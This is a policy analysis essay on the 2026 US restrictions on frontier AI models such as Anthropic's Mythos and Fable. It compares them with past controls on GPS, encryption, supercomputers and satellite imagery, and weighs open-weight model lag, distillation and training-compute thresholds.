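The executive order was supposed to replace this improvisation with a regular process by 1 August. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, and officials described it the next day to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials did not plan to publish the framework and would share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

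Everything publicly known about the framework comes from people at those meetings. They told Axios that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" (*Scoop*, 2026). It exempts open-weight models. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials said they were considering whether to include these too.

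The exemption covers open-weight models, which are the hardest to withdraw once released. If officials think these models are too weak to matter, the exemption is unnecessary, because the condition about state-of-the-art capabilities would already exclude them. Officials may have wanted to avoid a fight over whether the government can restrict publication, or they may have had no way to enforce a delay on foreign developers.

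The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why the framework was private. Part of the reason is that the executive order makes the test classified. If the test's threshold were public, a developer could adjust a model to score just below it, and hostile governments could learn which attacks worried the NSA. Companies also want officials to keep the details of unreleased models confidential.

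These reasons justify hiding the test questions and results, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding how long a review lasts, who decides and how a company can object.

The objections to secrecy came from several directions:

- The public cannot check the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter regulation, argued that a safety rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it, Fortune (2026) reported.
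- Officials have too much discretion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's policy.
- Fewer companies may take part. People in the industry told Semafor that firms left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew little about.
- Large companies gain an advantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones, while officials had largely left open-source developers out.

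The last objection is weaker while open-weight models are exempt, since their developers have no review to prepare for. It would become much stronger if officials extended the framework to those models. A small company building a closed model already has this problem, because it can't design its tests or plan a launch date around rules it hasn't seen.

The White House still had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), or by mid-October, when Adam Conner wrote about it for the legal publication Lawfare.

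### What allied governments could use

Allies had some access before June. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic had international partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for software defenders. The 12 June order made no exception for allies, so their governments and companies lost access to both versions along with everyone else.

The letter of 26 June restored access to Mythos only for American institutions. European officials and other allies told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. They regained access to Fable on 1 July, but its safeguards block much of the security work a government would want the model for. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government on giving Mythos to its foreign partners, but gave no date.

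It is unclear whether the August framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists this as an open question. The framework evidently does not stop all sharing, because the UK AI Security Institute described tests on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 in its December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. But access for safety testing is limited, and it does not mean that Britain could use Mythos to search its hospitals' or banks' software for flaws.

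### The position in early December

Anthropic released the next pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, they again share one underlying model. Fable is generally available, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is still restricted, but no longer only to partners that Anthropic has invited. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for Anthropic's approval to use it.

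The June letter no longer imposes a special licence requirement on these models; the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists it as revoked. BIS's November rule on remote computing requires licences for chips, not for models, and ended the unused control on model weights. The June letter rested on the theory that a foreigner's use of a hosted model is an export. BIS has neither adopted that theory as a general rule nor renounced it, and Lutnick's letter of 30 June left open using it against Anthropic again.

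In December the dispute moved from AI models to discoveries made with them. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses in cryptography found in their research. According to the news site Digg, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, the companies said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

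There is a good case for briefly delaying publication of an attack on weak encryption, because engineers need time to replace the encryption and criminals could use the attack immediately. But the NSA also intercepts foreign communications, so it could benefit if other countries kept using encryption it knew how to break. Outsiders can't tell whether a request for secrecy is meant to give engineers time or to protect the NSA's ability to read those communications.

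The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, she argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If she is right, the restriction helps only until another laboratory finds the same weaknesses, and defenders need to repair them before then.

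## How far the earlier cases apply to AI models

The US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 prompted several writers to look for precedents. Most chose GPS or encryption, and they disagreed about what lessons to draw from those cases.

### Published comparisons

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) call GPS a close parallel to frontier AI. They argue that the mere possibility of losing the signal led allies and rivals to build their own systems, and that frontier AI will cause similar duplication. This explanation is too simple for Europe's Galileo system, since the European Commission also wanted a share of the satellite navigation market. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises of access are even less believable for AI, because private companies supply it and answer to shareholders and creditors.

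Porteous and Kaplan (2026), in *GPS and the Limits of Control*, take a more favourable view of Selective Availability (SA), the deliberate error in civilian GPS. They call it an "interim pacing solution" that gave the United States time to develop regional jamming and plan a better-protected military signal. They argue that today's AI limits have no such successor, because research into better tests and hardware checks proceeds "on the budget and timescale of a side project". They give SA a little too much credit, since the armed services opposed ending it and President Clinton's deadline probably did much to produce the replacement.

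Opponents of controls usually cite encryption. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report, had already cited it as a warning to AI policymakers. EFF, a civil-liberties group, says its challenge to the encryption rules in the Bernstein case helped establish that code is speech, and that limits on AI models raise the same concerns. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the 1990s lawsuits, that the government can control intangible code. Bernstein doesn't firmly support either reading, because the appeals court withdrew its ruling.

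Lewis, in *H200*, compares today's limits on AI chips to the MTOPS limits on computers, which buyers could get round by combining chips. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) compares AI models to arms exports, in which the United States has sometimes kept the most advanced equipment for itself and sold allies a more controlled alternative. Allies may similarly receive AI models after a delay, with their use monitored, or with access that can be revoked.

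None of these writers discusses satellite images, but officials used very similar methods to restrict access to images and AI models in 2026. They asked Planet to withhold pictures and OpenAI to limit its customers, and both companies agreed without a formal order.

### The cases side by side

These writers don't compare all four earlier technologies with AI either. The judgements in the table are based on the history of each restriction, not on the writers' articles.

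| Restriction | Served or shipped | Substitutes abroad | Cost of getting round it | Harm to the restricting side's own users | Who was exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast computers, to 2006 | Shipped | Japanese machines, under similar controls; later, local clusters | High at first, low once clusters were common | Lost sales and paperwork for manufacturers | Close allies, from most licences |
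| Civilian GPS, 1990–2000 | Served | Russia's GLONASS and local correction stations | Several hundred dollars and a subscription | Poorer accuracy for all civilians without corrections | American and allied forces, a few approved civilians |
| Encryption, 1992–2000 | Shipped | Many separate programs, few built into ordinary software | Low for a determined user | Weaker security at home, with effects until 2015 | Banking products, American-controlled companies abroad |
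| Satellite images, 2001 and 2025–26 | Served, until the customer has the file | Few sharp ones in 2001, many by 2026 | A few hundred dollars a picture, or a friendly government | Less evidence for journalists and aid workers | US agencies and users they approved |
| Hosted AI models, 2026 | Served | Open-weight models some months behind | A free download and rented computers | Lost service in June, weaker tools for many defenders | Partners chosen by companies, officials or both |

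Supercomputer controls remained effective longest, because for years the only way to get around them was to design another supercomputer or obtain one illegally. By contrast, surveyors were already correcting GPS errors before Selective Availability, the deliberate degrading of the civilian signal, began.

The June order also threatened the companies' own research. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) say in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American AI companies were born abroad, and conclude that a ban on foreigners would lock out most of the engineers. The share locked out would probably be lower, since many people born abroad have become American citizens. Still, none of the earlier restrictions cut off so many of the people building the restricted product.

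### A hosted model and a satellite signal

Hosted models and GPS signals are both delivered as a service, but an AI company can refuse individual customers, which the operators of civilian GPS could not do. Porteous and Kaplan therefore favour targeted denial, with identity checks, monitoring and refusal of service to known offenders. This would avoid the main fault of Selective Availability (SA), which degraded the signal for everyone. They cite a 1994 forecast that sales of GPS receivers and systems over the following decade would reach $42 billion with SA and $64 billion without it.

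They also liken Anthropic's Fable to the degraded signal, because Fable passes some questions about biology and cyberattacks to a weaker model while its own abilities remain intact. The comparison is useful, but people get round the two restrictions in different ways. Differential GPS worked however large the Air Force made the error, whereas a jailbreak relies on a gap in the safeguards that the company may be able to close, as Anthropic largely did with Amazon's technique. An AI user also can't work out a missing answer by measuring how bad the substitute is.

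The main weakness of the comparison is that AI models have more suppliers. The United States ran GPS alone and had one serious foreign rival. Porteous and Kaplan count more than a dozen AI developers not far behind the leaders.

### Open weights and exported code

Published model weights are much more like the encryption programs of the 1990s. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that they resemble encryption more than centrifuges because anyone can copy them instantly, and that export controls work better on objects that officials can trace. Britain's AI Security Institute also stresses that publication can't be undone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

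The likeness has at least three limits:

- Few organisations can produce the original. One programmer wrote PGP, while Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a leading AI training programme in 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A government could therefore watch the few likely publishers in its own country, though not those abroad.
- The largest models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. A criminal could rent that many, but couldn't run the full model on a laptop.
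- The free-speech argument may be weaker. The Bernstein ruling protected source code as a way for people to exchange ideas, and nobody can read trillions of parameters that way.

By July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. These would keep a foreign product out, the reverse of the export controls on encryption. They would mostly bind law-abiding American companies, since attackers could keep using the copies they already had. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington. Both sides had commercial reasons for their positions.

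### How far the substitutes trail

Researchers usually measure the lag between open-weight and closed models by how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open-weight ones do now. The research organisation Epoch AI lists several estimates on its page *Open-weight models*. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models*, uses 17 sets of test questions and separates those that developers could have seen from those kept private.

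| Published | What the models did | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI's overall index | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI's overall index | 4 months on average since January |
| 2026 | Public tests, in *How far behind are open models* | 4–6 months |
| 2026 | Private tests, in *How far behind are open models* | 8–10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI's cybersecurity tests | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
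| October 2026 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |

The private tests probably measure general ability better, because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not. But the private tests may exaggerate the lag somewhat, since testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts, whose versions can perform slightly worse. The 2026 estimates of the lag all fall between four and ten months.

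This past lag doesn't mean that an open-weight model will match today's best closed model in six months. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict when open-weight models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April.

Measuring the lag in months can also hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. In June, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that attackers could no longer be denied such abilities. A joint British and American assessment in July, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe, suggests that this was premature. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 browser flaws, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. It completed an attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.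 The testers had turned off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from them.

Even so, a weaker model can be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received the updates.

### Copying a model through its answers

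Receiving GPS signals doesn't enable anyone to build a satellite, but a developer can use an AI model's answers to train another model to do some of what the first can do. This is called distillation. The new model does not contain the original's weights, and it tends to be best at the kinds of task that its developer asked the original about. The developer also needs a reasonably capable model to start with and the computing power to train it.

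The most important difference between a hosted model and the earlier technologies provided as a service is that selling millions of a model's answers may help a competitor build a substitute. A satellite company that sells a picture reveals only one view of one place.

A short list of approved users makes copying harder, because fewer people can collect answers and the company can watch each account more closely. Fable's safeguards help more narrowly. When a weaker model answers a hacking question in Fable's place, a copier learns nothing from Fable's hacking skills, but can still collect Fable's answers on history or ordinary programming.

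Outsiders can't easily tell how much the Chinese open-weight models owe to distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind amid export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If the lag grows, that would fit the view that distillation mattered, but a chip shortage could have the same effect.

### Training thresholds and MTOPS

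The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Like the old MTOPS limits, this threshold let a company calculate whether it needed a licence without testing what its product could do.

Both measures can miss a combination of smaller parts. Buyers built clusters from computers that were each below the MTOPS limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that developers could avoid a training threshold by using distillation, training an existing model further, or splitting a training run into parts that don't have to be reported.

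But the MTOPS limit only had to rise, because ordinary computers kept getting faster. A training threshold comes under pressure from both directions. The same paper says that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. According to research that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability about every eight months. Over two years, these rates imply:

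- To keep covering only the largest models, the threshold would have to double four times, from 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations.
- To keep covering models with the same ability, it would have to halve three times, to about 1.25 × 10²⁵.

Officials who want to protect a lead should therefore raise the threshold, while those who fear a particular dangerous ability should lower it. After two years, the thresholds the two groups would want would differ by a factor of 128.

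The amount of computation used to train a model can be a poor predictor of its ability. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, five times the 2025 threshold. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months later and scored about the same on Epoch's index, with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about one eighty-sixth as many. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 is several times too high, the threshold would have separated two models of similar ability.

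*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, suggests using training effort only as a first filter, to decide which models to test more closely. That seems sensible. The unpublished US framework of August 2026 reportedly relies on capability instead, though outsiders can't check how it measures capability.

In the 1995 Stanford study, the floor was the fastest computer that a determined buyer could get despite the restrictions. The equivalent in AI is the best open-weight model. An ability that Kimi K3 already has is below that floor, regardless of the training threshold.

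### Would allies build a Galileo for AI?

Europe took years to design and launch its own navigation satellites, but a company that loses access to Fable can download a substitute the same day. The substitute will be weaker, and few countries could build a model as good as Fable. Woodward and Rogoyski say the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI. They think most other countries should instead run open-weight or licensed models on domestic computers, which might cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

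Graylin and Rosenwasser say this shift has begun. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised access without borders. They also report that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. The order may have shaped Z.ai's advertising, but the company could not have trained the model in a day. Much of the growth on OpenRouter probably also came before June, and low prices may explain it better than fear of American controls.

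### Do restrictions always fail?

Most of the best-known restrictions have ended. Their end produced court rulings, declassified memos and interviews with the officials involved, while restrictions that still work attract less attention. Selective Availability and the 40-bit encryption limit are therefore too biased a sample to show that control always fails.

The encrypted military GPS signal is the obvious counterexample, because the United States closed it to unauthorised users in 1994 and it remains closed. Porteous and Kaplan note that this encryption was much harder to defeat than Selective Availability (SA). The signal also had few authorised users, and civilians had little reason to try to break the encryption once their own signal was good enough. But closing the signal mainly preserved the military's better resistance to jamming, not its lead in accuracy.

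Lewis doubts that controls can deny rivals much, but lists designs for military jet engine components among the few successes. Those controls covered both the parts and the knowledge needed to make them. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, argues that controls on nuclear material, chemical ingredients and biological agents have helped keep catastrophes rare, and that AI chips are similar enough to control in the same way.

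The argument fits chips better than models, because chips can't be downloaded. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* says that limits on chipmaking tools also held back China's production of the fast memory that AI chips need. Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed anyway. Whether it narrowed depends on the measure, and *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap has grown since January 2025. Even a narrower gap would not prove that the controls had no effect, because the gap might have narrowed faster without them.

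Anthropic's two versions resemble GPS after 2000 in that most people get a good public product and a small group gets more. Unlike with GPS, a rival's model could match Mythos without anyone breaking into Anthropic's systems.

### What a delay is worth

American intelligence officials valued each extra year before encryption spread. A one- or two-year restriction on a single AI model, however, would probably lose much of its usefulness before it ended. If open-weight models stay about six months behind the leading models, an attacker could get similar help from one of them for the last 18 months of a two-year restriction. A rule that always holds back the newest models for a few months would make more sense, because it would give defenders a head start on each new model.

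How much that head start helps depends on what defenders do with it. The thousands of flaws that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found are a strong argument for a short delay. But the Firefox attacks show that even after developers fix a flaw, users have to receive the update before attackers study it.

A delay matters more if AI speeds up its own development. Epoch AI found that a four-month lag in early 2026 equaled 8 points on its index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress became twice as fast, the same lag would equal 16 points. A year's delay could then give the leader an advantage that a rival might never overcome, unless the rival's own models also sped up its research.

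Restricting customers' access does not by itself slow a developer that keeps using the model internally. It could widen the gap between the company and everyone else, including the officials who are supposed to check it. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government for tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to Porteous and Kaplan. That would require limiting development, whereas all the restrictions in the table limited access.

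### Signs that control is tightening

Four features of the earlier cases have returned with AI. Each makes a restriction harder to challenge, but each also has an innocent explanation:

- Secret criteria: Clinton's 1994 satellite directive was secret, and so is the August 2026 framework for AI models. Secrecy can hide favouritism, but it can also keep developers from adjusting a model to pass a test.
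- Requests in place of rules: Planet and OpenAI both acted on requests, which gave a court little to review. A request is also faster than an order and easier to withdraw.
- Favoured exemptions: the encryption rules made exceptions for banks and American-controlled companies, and Mythos returned first to American institutions on a government list. Large companies benefited, but many of them also run software that millions of people depend on.
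- No end date: Planet's hold on images was indefinite, and the Commerce Secretary's letter of 30 June let him restore Anthropic's licence requirement. Officials may simply not know when a danger will pass.

These features are more worrying in combination than alone, but they still don't show why officials acted. EFF criticises the June order for singling out one company without clear standards, but leaves open whether the government wanted to punish Anthropic or made a misguided security decision.

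Better evidence would be an exemption granted on the basis of political loyalty instead of risk, or a limit that officials kept after equally capable models were freely available. Internal documents are better still. For example, the declassified memo on ending Selective Availability (SA) cast doubt on an official's public denial that foreign navigation systems had driven the decision.
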